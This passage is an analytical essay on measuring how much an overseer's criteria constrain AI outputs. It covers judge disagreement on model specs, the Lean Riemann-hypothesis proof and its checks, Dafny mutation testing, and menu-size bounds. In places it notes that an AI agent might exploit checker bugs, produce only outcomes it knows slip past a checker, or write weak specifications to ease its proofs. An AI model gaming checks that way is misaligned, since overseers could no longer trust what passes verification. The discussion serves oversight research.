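| one in ten | 3.3 bits | 0.001% |

A stricter criterion doesn't help. If S rose from 20 bits to 40 and the checker still wrongly accepted one bad outcome in a thousand, the effective selection would stay at just under 10 bits. The earlier model that accepted one non-palindrome in 2^400 has the same problem, since it achieves at most 400 of the 500 bits of selection that the palindrome criterion should provide.

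A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each has a false-accept rate of one in a thousand and both must approve, the combined rate is one in a million and the effective selection is about 19 bits. If they make the same mistakes, the effective selection remains about 10 bits.

The calculation assumes that outcomes occur in their default proportions. A machine that had learned which bad outcomes are accepted could produce only those, and the overseer would then learn nothing from acceptance.

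### How often judges disagree

Few studies can measure *f* directly for written standards of behaviour, because that requires someone who knows the correct verdicts. Disagreement is easier to measure. If a rule has one correct verdict for each case, at least one of two judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's model spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice, and collected responses from five OpenAI models. Three language models acted as judges. Each received the complete spec, a request and a response, and classified the response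 as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, and o3 and Gemini, the pair that agreed most, on 76.8%. Two judges who flagged responses at random, at the same rates as Claude and o3, would still agree about half the time. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and for the three judges together it was 0.42.

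So Claude and o3 must have been wrong about 16% of the time on average, if there was always a right answer. If the agreement rate refers to the same division into flagged and unflagged, o3 passed 22.5% of all the responses while Claude flagged them. If Claude was right every time, o3's false-accept rate was 47% and its effective selection was at most 1.1 bits. If o3 was right every time, Claude's false-accept rate was 28% and its effective selection was at most 1.8 bits. Zhang and colleagues designed these requests to be difficult, and the error rates on ordinary requests are presumably much lower.

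A more serious doubt is that some cases may have had no right answer. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The judge o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories seemed to conflict with the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than oversight. In such cases, as with Hart's toy car, more effort by the judges won't produce a correct verdict.

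*BanglaShield* (2026) gives a clearer example of how much agreement between judges can depend on a criterion's wording. Two model judges assessed 24,267 responses to prompts in Bangla. They agreed on whether the model had behaved correctly for 81.9% of the responses, but on whether it had complied with the request for only 48.2%. They differed mostly over partial answers and answers that redirected the user. Sometimes a judge recorded that the model had complied but also gave it zero for the degree of compliance. Because the responses were the same for both questions, a better definition of "complied" would probably improve agreement more than careful judging would.

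The choice of judge can also change the verdict on a whole model. *BMMS* (2026) used 40 test cases to check GPT-4o against hard constraints in its own specification. Three judges assessed the same records and found violations in 14, 9 and 17 cases, though the exact percentages don't mean much with so few cases. In *SpecEval* (2025), two judges' scores for the same model on the same specification could differ by more than 0.09.

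High agreement can be especially misleading for strict criteria. Suppose two judges each accept 1,000 of the million or so twenty-digit strings, with no overlap. They agree on 99.8% of the strings because they both reject nearly everything, yet they disagree about every string that either accepts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a milder form of this in practice. Its judges gave the label "safe" so often that their raw agreement made them look much more consistent than they were. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three judges scored responses from 0 to 4 with the same written rubric. The set of ratings with the highest rate of exact agreement, 81.0%, also had the lowest kappa, 0.26.

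Averaging makes judges more useful for some purposes. *PowerBench* (2026) found that one judge counted 16.0% of a set of responses as refusals and another counted 12.0%, but when refusal rates were compared between conditions, the two judges agreed on the direction of the difference in 71 of 75 comparisons. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with people on 300 samples of behaviour. For individual samples, the correlation between the model judges' average rating and the people's average rating was 0.60 for how guarded a model was and only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. That is reassuring for someone ranking models, but an overseer who has to accept or reject one outcome can't average over the others.

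### Is effort a kind of variety?

Ashby's definition suggests that the work of applying a criterion is not a measure of variety. He counts possibilities, and their number doesn't depend on how long anyone takes to choose among them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he imagines someone looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10^73 atoms. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need about 3 × 10^57 centuries. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, the same search would take just over four minutes at one question a second.

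Both methods make the same selection of about 243 bits. If effort measured variety, that selection would have two very different amounts of variety. The amount would also fall whenever someone invented a faster method, even though the criterion and the outcomes stayed the same.

The number of choice bits also doesn't depend on how much work it takes to apply a criterion. An overseer who can issue either of two criteria has 1 choice bit, whether the criteria take a second or a century to apply.

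Ashby's four minutes depend on questions about half the universe being as easy to answer as questions about one atom. He acknowledges this and says that the fast method requires a practical way of grouping the possibilities. His example is a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, which has about 8 × 10^69 settings, far too many to test one at a time. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, you can set the inputs separately and need at most 1,250 tests. If every input affects every part, there may be no such shortcut. As far as anyone knows, there is none for the hash criterion either, since learning that one string fails doesn't tell you where to look next.

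The case for counting effort starts from the fact that a regulator's channel capacity limits regulation. Ashby measures this capacity in bits per second or per day, so it depends on time. In one of his exercises, a general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day. He can't send more than that, however many different orders he could think of and however good his intelligence is. If each order took him twice as long, his daily limit would be half as large.

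A slow criterion limits an overseer in the same way. It lowers what Chin and colleagues call effective variety, the variety a system can use in practice, without changing its intrinsic variety. The atom search is consistent with this, because it concerns how much selection a choice requires, while channel capacity concerns how fast a regulator can supply that selection. Effort, like channel capacity, is better treated as a limit on whoever applies the criterion than as a measure of the criterion's variety, but the limit can be severe enough to determine whether oversight works.

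Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outcomes a day, 1% of them bad in no particular pattern, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each yes/no verdict. In an eight-hour day the reviewer gives 48 verdicts, or at most 48 bits. Identifying the bad outcomes takes about 808 bits a day. Checking the outcomes one at a time would take 209 reviewers. Asking well-chosen questions about whole batches, as in Ashby's search for the atom, would take at least 17 reviewers, and more if a question about a batch took longer than one about a single outcome.

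## Measurements on real formal specifications

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic, so reviewers don't have to read the proof to know that it is valid. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). They write the statement of a theorem in Lean's language and then supply a proof. The statement works as a criterion for proofs, because Lean accepts a text that proves exactly that statement and rejects any other.

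The most famous example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line to state. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

### One line about the zeta function

The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. A *zero* is an input for which it returns 0. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some exceptions that are easy to describe. In Lean the hypothesis fits on one line, which has five parts:

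- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the claim to zeros.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. (Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1.)
- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the number 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the two exceptions one at a time and proves in Lean what effect each removal has. The statement becomes false without the exception for trivial zeros, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't 1/2. Removing `s ≠ 1` leaves a statement equivalent to the original.

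The condition `s ≠ 1` is included because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function grows without limit near 1 and has no value at 1, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has to assign one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote Mathlib's version, explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that their construction divides by zero at 1, and Lean treats 1/0 as 0. The assigned value is therefore (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

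Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't have the clause, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value there had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is −0.98, so the clause is unnecessary, but it saves readers from having to work that out.

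So this clause excludes nothing, but under a different convention for division it might have decided whether the statement was true. A single character can matter just as much. Alpöge proved four other statements, three of them about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Two of these require the real part of s to be greater than 0. Changing "<" to "≤" would let in genuine zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so both statements would become false without getting longer.

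### What the line rests on

The statement is 92 characters long, including the punctuation that joins its parts. Six of its symbols aren't in ASCII, so a computer would normally store it in UTF-8, which takes 824 bits. Mathlib already contains this statement under the name `RiemannHypothesis`, so anyone who wants a proof can send just the name, which is 17 characters, or 136 bits. Mathematicians added the definition to the library before Alpöge and Claude found the proof, so the length of the message doesn't have to include it.

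The inclusive count is far larger. According to Hales, Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, but the hypothesis uses only part of this. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a file with the five statements in Alpöge's release and the material they depend on. The file has 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) and takes up 351 megabytes. It compresses to 47 megabytes, or about 376 million bits, which is more than 450,000 times the length of the one-line statement.

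That figure covers all five statements and is only an upper limit on the information they need. It is also larger than the amount a person would have to read to understand them. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, gives a better idea of the reading required. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of the Tau Ceti library, of which only about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions.

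Mathlib lacks even the definitions needed to state some theorems. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wrote that statement to ask for a proof would have to count those lines as part of the message.

### Four checks on 17 million lines

The day after Alpöge released the proof, Lean's users and developers declared full confidence in it. They had applied four tests that Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, had set out nine days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

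1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's definition.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
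4. The proof is valid. Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three tests, but people had to do the first, which required little reading. Artificial Wasteland counts nineteen lines for all five statements, including the line that imports Mathlib, and twenty-four with the list of axioms. The axioms matter because Lean lets anyone add new ones. Without a limit, someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

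A bug in a checker would cause false accepts. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit one instead. Breitner had not seen any agent do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This is better protection than using several ordinary checkers, which might all have the same bug.

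The time these tests took varied widely. One researcher's computer took 52 hours to compile the code on 20 processor cores. Sutherland ran two independent checkers on the exported proof: con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. If every thread was busy throughout, that is about 3.5 hours of computing for con-leche and 37 for nanoda. Both reached the same verdict on the same proof, so the difference is due to the checkers, not the statement.

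### A condition that is always true

J. L. Nielsen argued that the release contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At one point the proof relies on a condition named `anyGeometry`, which sounds like a geometric requirement but is defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code established only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the code and traced everything the final theorem depends on, a total of 1,478,219 items. Nielsen was right about the condition. The proof uses the trivial condition `anyGeometry` and never uses `geoOf`, a more demanding one also in the code. The proof creates a certificate that `anyGeometry` holds and passes it from step to step, but Schiller found no step that extracts any information from the certificate.

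Even without this finding, Nielsen's conclusion wouldn't follow. A theorem of the form "if X, then P" is worthless when X is impossible, because it never applies, but it amounts to P when X is always true. Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two entries, "True" and "5 = 2 + 3", where you can still read off the second entry even though the first is useless.

Schiller traced only one of the three constructions that Nielsen criticised and didn't test whether the proof would still compile with the trivial condition removed. These gaps limit what we know about how the proof works but don't affect its validity, which depends on the checkers.

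An empty condition would be much more serious in the statement. Suppose Mathlib had mistakenly defined the zeta function as 1 everywhere. The function would have no zeros, so the one-line statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a very short proof of it. An overseer who asks for a proof can therefore ignore strange definitions inside the proof, but not in the statement or anything the statement relies on.

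### The same statement with a shorter proof

On 25 November 2026 Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, released a much shorter proof written with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that it has about 76,000 lines and that its five theorem statements are identical to those in the original. It compiled without errors on the University of Waterloo's computers, and six checkers accepted it. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 220 in five days with no change to the statements.

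Sernau's team achieved most of the reduction by rewriting the proof rather than deleting unused code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that volunteers had already tried deleting unused code, but they could cut only about 8% of the lines and their version never compiled. The original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, whereas the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

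Checking had become much cheaper, but exactly the same texts counted as valid proofs as before.

The short proof does limit how narrow the criterion can be. Adding a comment to the end of a valid proof leaves it valid. So if a proof takes P bits, at least about one in 2^P of all longer texts is a valid proof, and the selection bits S for those texts are at most about P. Assuming 50 characters per line, the original proof gives a limit of 6.8 billion bits, and the short one lowers it to about 30 million.

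In principle, the statement is even enough to single out one proof, the first valid one in a list of all texts ordered by length. But no computer could finish that search, and a mathematician and a very capable machine worked for weeks to find a proof.

The two statements have the same text, but identical text guarantees an identical criterion only if the interpreter is also identical, and the proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that the top-level definitions match but some lower-level ones don't, and that the people who compared them hadn't formally proved the two versions equivalent. Its own 32 theorems about the statements work in both versions, so a difference that matters is unlikely.

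Both proofs meet the criterion, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the original proof from beginning to end, and that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of AI models. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen key steps for granted. Checking a proof against the Lean statement does not distinguish an illuminating proof from an incomprehensible one. Judging whether a proof explains the theorem would require a different criterion, which people would probably have to apply.

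### Which of the counts we can measure

The table applies the different counts to the one-line statement, with the outcomes taken to be texts that might prove it.

| What we count | Riemann hypothesis | How well we can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 92 characters, or 824 bits | exactly, for a given encoding |
| Cells | 2: valid proofs and everything else | exactly |
| Selection bits | at most about 30 million, at 50 characters per line | only an upper limit |
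| Content of the interpreter | at most about 376 million bits of definitions and supporting material, for all five statements | only an upper limit |
| Work of checking the long proof | about 3.5 or 37 hours of computing | well, but only for a given checker and machine |
| Work of checking the statement | expert reading of the line and its definitions | poorly |

Length and the number of cells are the easiest to measure, but they are the least useful for judging whether the statement is right, because a misstatement could have the same length and number of cells. The upper limits don't help much either, since better compression or a shorter proof could lower them.

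The table omits choice bits because they depend on what else the person asking could have asked for. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Someone who could ask a machine for a proof of any one of the seven would have 2.8 choice bits, and someone who could ask only for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have none.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, because experts had already scrutinised the statement. Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers, to show how easily a new statement can go wrong. The faulty version it gives says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

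Someone would probably notice this mistake quickly, because no one could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone restricted *a*, *b* and *c* to odd numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* would be even and *cⁿ* would be odd, so the two sides could never be equal. A checker would accept a proof of a few lines, and a careless reader might think the proof had settled Fermat's Last Theorem.

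The same asymmetry applies to the classification of finite simple groups. Xena considers Axiom's proof of the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. The definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and Xena mentions not having met anyone who claimed to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

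Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with some Lean code. Xena finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

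### Testing a specification with broken programs

We can test a software specification more directly by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still meets the specification. Researchers often do this in Dafny, a programming language in which the author writes a specification next to the code. The specification may include *preconditions*, which the inputs must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the results must satisfy. Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

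The method is called *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and introduces one small fault into each, for example by replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a line. If Dafny can no longer prove that a copy meets the specification, that copy counts as rejected. The share of copies rejected is a rough measure of how much the specification rules out.

*MutDafny* (2025) applied this test to a large collection of Dafny programs. On average, their specifications rejected 82% of the altered copies. The rejection rate for the middle half of the programs ranged from 76% to 96%, so some specifications were much looser than others.

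An altered copy that passes isn't always faulty, because some changes don't affect what a program does. The researchers therefore picked 24 files and examined 284 altered copies that had passed despite a postcondition. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 50 were inconclusive. The other 77 revealed five weaknesses in the specifications, and Dafny rejected all 77 once the researchers had strengthened those specifications. In one example, the specifications of two methods that work on a tree (a branching data structure) allowed a faulty version that left the tree unchanged.

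If the 284 copies are typical of the 18% that passed, then between 27% and 45% of the passing copies are faulty, depending on how we count the inconclusive ones. The false-accept rate, which is the share of all faulty copies that the specifications accept, would then be roughly 6% to 9%. By the bound on false accepts, the specifications' effective selection against faults of this kind would be at most about 4 bits.

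The real figure may well be lower. *DSpec2Test* (2026) points out that a rejected copy may behave correctly, because a change can break the annotations Dafny needs for its proof without affecting what the program does. Some of the 82% were therefore probably false alarms. The sample of 284 also left out methods with no postcondition, whose specifications have less in them that could catch a fault. The edits were also small and random, whereas a machine looking for the easiest way to satisfy a specification wouldn't keep to programs that differ from a correct one in a single place.

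### Specifications written by machines

Mutation testing can also help train models to write specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) changes the outputs instead of the program. It runs a correct program on some inputs, then uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers that are off by one. A specification's score is the share of these wrong outputs it rejects, and this score serves as a reward during training.

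One of its examples is a program that finds the largest number in a list. A weak specification for it requires only that the list has more than one element and that the result *m* is at least 0. For the list 3, 7, this accepts the correct answer, 7, but also 6, 8 and 100. The specification would score 0% if the test used only 6 and 8 as wrong outputs, and 100% if it used only −3 and −7. Because the score depends on which wrong outputs are chosen, the model is meant to produce plausible ones.

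A benchmark also has to score the specification separately from the proof. Otherwise, a model that writes both could choose a weak specification, which is usually easier to prove. *VERINA* (2025) criticises some earlier tests for combining the two. It tests models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean, and includes examples that people have verified. An overseer also needs to judge the specification separately, because a machine's proof that its code meets its own specification doesn't show that the specification rules out anything the overseer cares about.

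### Does length predict what a specification excludes?

The program that finds the largest number is so simple that we can calculate exactly how much each part of its specification excludes. Suppose the result can be any of the 256 whole numbers from −128 to 127, and the list is still 3, 7.

| Postcondition in Dafny | Characters | Results accepted | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m >= 0` | 6 | 128 | 1 |
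| `m in a[..]` | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| `forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]` | 43 | 121 | 1.08 |
| the previous two together | 57 | 1 | 8 |

The 10-character condition requires the result to be in the list, and it excludes most of the wrong results. The 43-character condition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, which here excludes hardly more than "at least 0" would. The longer condition is still essential, because without it the program could return 3.

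The figures also depend on the input, so how strict a specification is can vary even though its length doesn't. For the list 100, 120, the same 43 characters allow only the eight results from 120 to 127, which amounts to 5 selection bits.

So length doesn't predict how much these specifications exclude. In the Riemann hypothesis, too, the `s ≠ 1` clause excludes nothing, while a single inequality sign in the related statements is crucial. These are individual examples, so longer specifications could still exclude more on average. Testing this would require comparing length with rejection rates across many programs.

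A long specification can also leave out something important. In 2009, a team in Australia completed the main proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, a high-level specification of about 4,900 lines, and about 200,000 lines of proof. The specification was more than half as long as the code because it had to describe what every operation of the kernel should do. But the proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct, so a fault in any of these could still make the kernel misbehave.

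## Whether a low-variety overseer can write an adequate specification

None of these measurements settles whether an overseer with few options can write a good enough specification, but some people think Ashby's law does. *The CASE Framework* argues that unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays the same. It proposes that companies compare the two varieties at peak load and deploy no agents until they have closed the gap.

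Applied to specifications, the argument has three premises:

1. An overseer with C choice bits can issue at most 2^C different criteria.
2. An adequate criterion needs V bits of variety.
3. C is less than V.

The conclusion is that the overseer can't issue an adequate criterion.

Whether this works depends on how we count V. Suppose the good outcomes are the palindromes among the twenty-digit strings, and the overseer can choose from 32 criteria, one of which is "Reads the same backwards". Choosing one of the 32 takes 5 bits, so C is 5 bits, and the overseer can succeed by choosing that criterion.

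| How we count V | V for the palindrome criterion | What happens to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Length in ASCII | 192 bits | C is less than V, but the conclusion is false |
| Number of cells | 1 bit | C is more than V, so nothing follows |
| Selection bits | 10 bits | C is less than V, but the conclusion is false |
| Work of applying it | up to ten comparisons | C and V have different units, so we can't compare them |

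We can repair the argument for length by replacing C with the length of the longest text the overseer can send. An overseer limited to 100 bits can't send "Reads the same backwards", but can send "All zeros", which takes 72 bits and accepts only one string, a palindrome. So the second premise is false if V is the length of a text that accepts all the palindromes.

Counting cells overstates an overseer's ability to write an adequate specification. An overseer who can issue only "begins with a 1" or "begins with a 0" has enough variety by that count, but neither criterion helps someone who wants a palindrome.

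The second premise is true for selection bits. If a share *g* of the outcomes is good, a criterion that accepts only good ones must provide at least log₂(1/*g*) bits of selection. But C puts no limit on S, because even a menu with a single entry can contain a very strict criterion.

If variety is measured by the work of applying a specification, the third premise has to become a claim about time, such as that a verdict takes a week and the reviewer has an hour. The conclusion then changes too, because people who lack the time to apply a criterion can still write it.

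The argument does work if V is the number of choice bits a menu needs to contain an adequate criterion *whatever the good outcomes turn out to be*. A committee with only one draft standard has no choice bits. Its draft may happen to be good, but the committee can't rely on that, just as Ashby's regulator can't rely on D always making the same move. So we need to work out how large this V is.

### Accepting only good outcomes

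Let G be the set of good outcomes and A the set of outcomes a criterion accepts. The criterion draws the exact boundary if A equals G. To be adequate, it only has to accept at least one outcome and no bad ones, so it may reject some good outcomes.

One-sided adequacy takes far fewer choice bits than drawing every possible boundary. On the twenty-digit strings, a menu that can draw every boundary needs a separate criterion for each set of strings, which takes 1,048,576 choice bits. For one-sided adequacy, each menu entry can name a single outcome. Since (1 − *g*)N outcomes are bad, a menu with more entries than that must include at least one adequate criterion. A menu that names every outcome therefore contains an adequate criterion whenever any outcome is good, and it needs only log₂ N choice bits, which is 20 for these strings.

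Broader criteria can't improve on this guarantee. If a menu has at most (1 − *g*)N criteria, then picking one accepted outcome for each criterion gives at most (1 − *g*)N outcomes, which could all be bad. Every criterion would then accept a bad outcome. So when we know only how many outcomes are good, a list of single outcomes is as good as any menu of the same size.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the good outcomes are exactly the ones the menu leaves out. If they are scattered at random, a much smaller menu usually works. The chance that *k* entries all miss is about

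(1 − *g*)^*k*

Suppose one string in 1,024 is good, so log₂(1/*g*) is 10. A menu of 1,024 entries, or 10 choice bits, contains no good string 37% of the time. Each extra bit doubles the number of entries, which squares the chance of missing, so that chance falls to 14% with 11 bits, 2% with 12 and 0.03% with 13.

The table compares the choice bits needed for the three tasks. In the second column, everyone knows in advance how many strings are good, so the exact boundary requires fewer bits.

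| Good strings | Exact boundary | One good string, guaranteed | One good string, 99% of the time if scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | about 1,048,566 | 19 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | about 11,710 | just under 20 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19.99 |

One-sidedness saves the most when there are many good outcomes and saves nothing when there is only one, because naming that outcome also draws the exact boundary.

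### One menu for many possible wishes

We can usually narrow an overseer's good set to a range of candidates, rather than treating the overseer's wishes as completely unknown or completely random. We then want a single menu that contains at least one item from each candidate set.

Computer scientists call such a menu a *hitting set*. *A polynomial-time construction of a hitting set for read-once branching programs* (2021) defines it as a set of inputs that includes at least one accepted input for every test in a class, provided the test accepts at least a share ε of all inputs. A hitting set is a weaker, one-sided version of a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs must pass each test about as often as random inputs do.

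*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) gives a random method of drawing up a menu that hits all of M candidate sets, each containing at least a share *g* of the outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(log₂ M + log₂(1/δ)) × (4/*g* − 1)

entries. The number of candidates appears only through its logarithm, and taking the logarithm of the menu's size to get choice bits shrinks its effect again.

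In one example, the candidates are all the good sets of 1,000-digit strings that someone could describe on one page of 16,000 bits and that contain at least 1/1,024 of all the strings. There are fewer than 2^16,001 of these sets. With a 0.1% risk of failure, the menu needs about 66 million entries, or 26 choice bits. To specify the exact boundary of any of these sets, an overseer might have to send the whole page.

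The machine also needs access to the menu, and storing 66 million strings would take 66 billion bits. A *hitting set generator* avoids this storage by computing each entry from its number. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* cites a theorem that efficient generators exist for all tests that moderate-size circuits can carry out, but the theorem relies on an unproved assumption about how hard certain problems are.

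### When each action suits only one target

The pessimistic argument also exists as a theorem. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as a channel in two stages. People first turn what they value into judgements and then turn those judgements into signals, and each stage can carry only so much information. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, the channel carries C bits on average, and an action is simply right or wrong. Then the machine's error rate is at least

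1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With about a million targets (2^20) and a 10-bit channel, the machine must be wrong at least 45% of the time.

An overseer with only 1,024 possible messages would do far worse than that, because those messages can lead to at most 1,024 actions, enough for one target in 1,024. Cao's figure is lower because it assumes a limit on the average amount of information sent. An overseer who sent the full 20 bits half the time and nothing otherwise would also average 10 bits, but would fail only about half the time.

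The proof assumes that each target has its own action, which is bad for every other target. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where one-sided adequacy gives no advantage. Suppose instead that for each of the million targets, one outcome in 1,024 is good, so that many targets share good outcomes. By the hitting-set formula, a menu of about 123,000 outcomes, or 17 bits, is enough to include a good outcome for every target. If each outcome suited only one target, the same menu would fail for seven targets in eight.

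The theorem is correct, but whether it applies to a real overseer depends on how much overlap there is among the things people might want. Two patients with different illnesses may each need a drug that would harm the other patient, while two people who want a quiet evening can probably be happy with the same restaurant.

### Knowing which entry is good

A menu with a good entry is useful only to someone who can find that entry. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds this condition to Ashby's law. A regulator needs enough actions, but it must also know which one to take. In the extended inequality, by the systems theorist Arvid Aulin, the variety left in the outcomes is at least

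H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R) − K

H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) is the entropy of the regulator's actions, and K is buffering. The new term, H(R given D), measures how uncertain the regulator's action remains when the disturbance is known.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely situations, each calling for a different one of 1,024 entries, with no buffering. An overseer who always knows the right entry can reduce the remaining variety to 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 bits. One who picks at random leaves at least 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 bits, as much as if there were no menu. One who can narrow the choice to 32 entries and must then guess leaves at least 5 bits. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that a longer menu makes it harder to choose the right entry, because there are more to choose from.

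An overseer who can recognise a good outcome can search for one by checking possible outcomes one at a time. If one in 1,024 is good, the search takes about 1,024 checks on average, or about 171 hours at ten minutes a check. If the overseer wrongly accepts one bad outcome in a thousand, the first outcome accepted is about as likely to be bad as good. The overseer could let the machine choose instead, but would then be relying on the machine's judgement.

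### What a narrow criterion gives up

Naming a single good outcome also means rejecting all the others. A traveller who asks a machine to book seat 14C on the 9:05 train on Tuesday has given it an adequate criterion if that seat would suit them. But if someone else has already booked the seat, the machine can't satisfy the request, even though the next seat would have been just as good.

If each good outcome has an independent 50% chance of being unavailable, a criterion that accepts one of them fails half the time, while a criterion that accepts ten fails once in 1,024 times. But when the good outcomes have no pattern, picking out ten takes roughly ten times as many choice bits as picking out one. A broad rule such as "any seat on a train that arrives by noon" takes far fewer bits, but it may accept a seat the traveller would hate.

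The definition of adequacy also treats all good outcomes alike. Someone who names the first acceptable outcome they find may miss a far better one. This matters little when choosing a train seat, but could matter a lot when choosing a medical treatment or setting a national budget.

### A policy for a thousand situations

So far each outcome has been a single string or a single booking. But an overseer often wants a criterion for how a machine should behave in many situations. An outcome is then a whole policy, which fixes a response to each situation.

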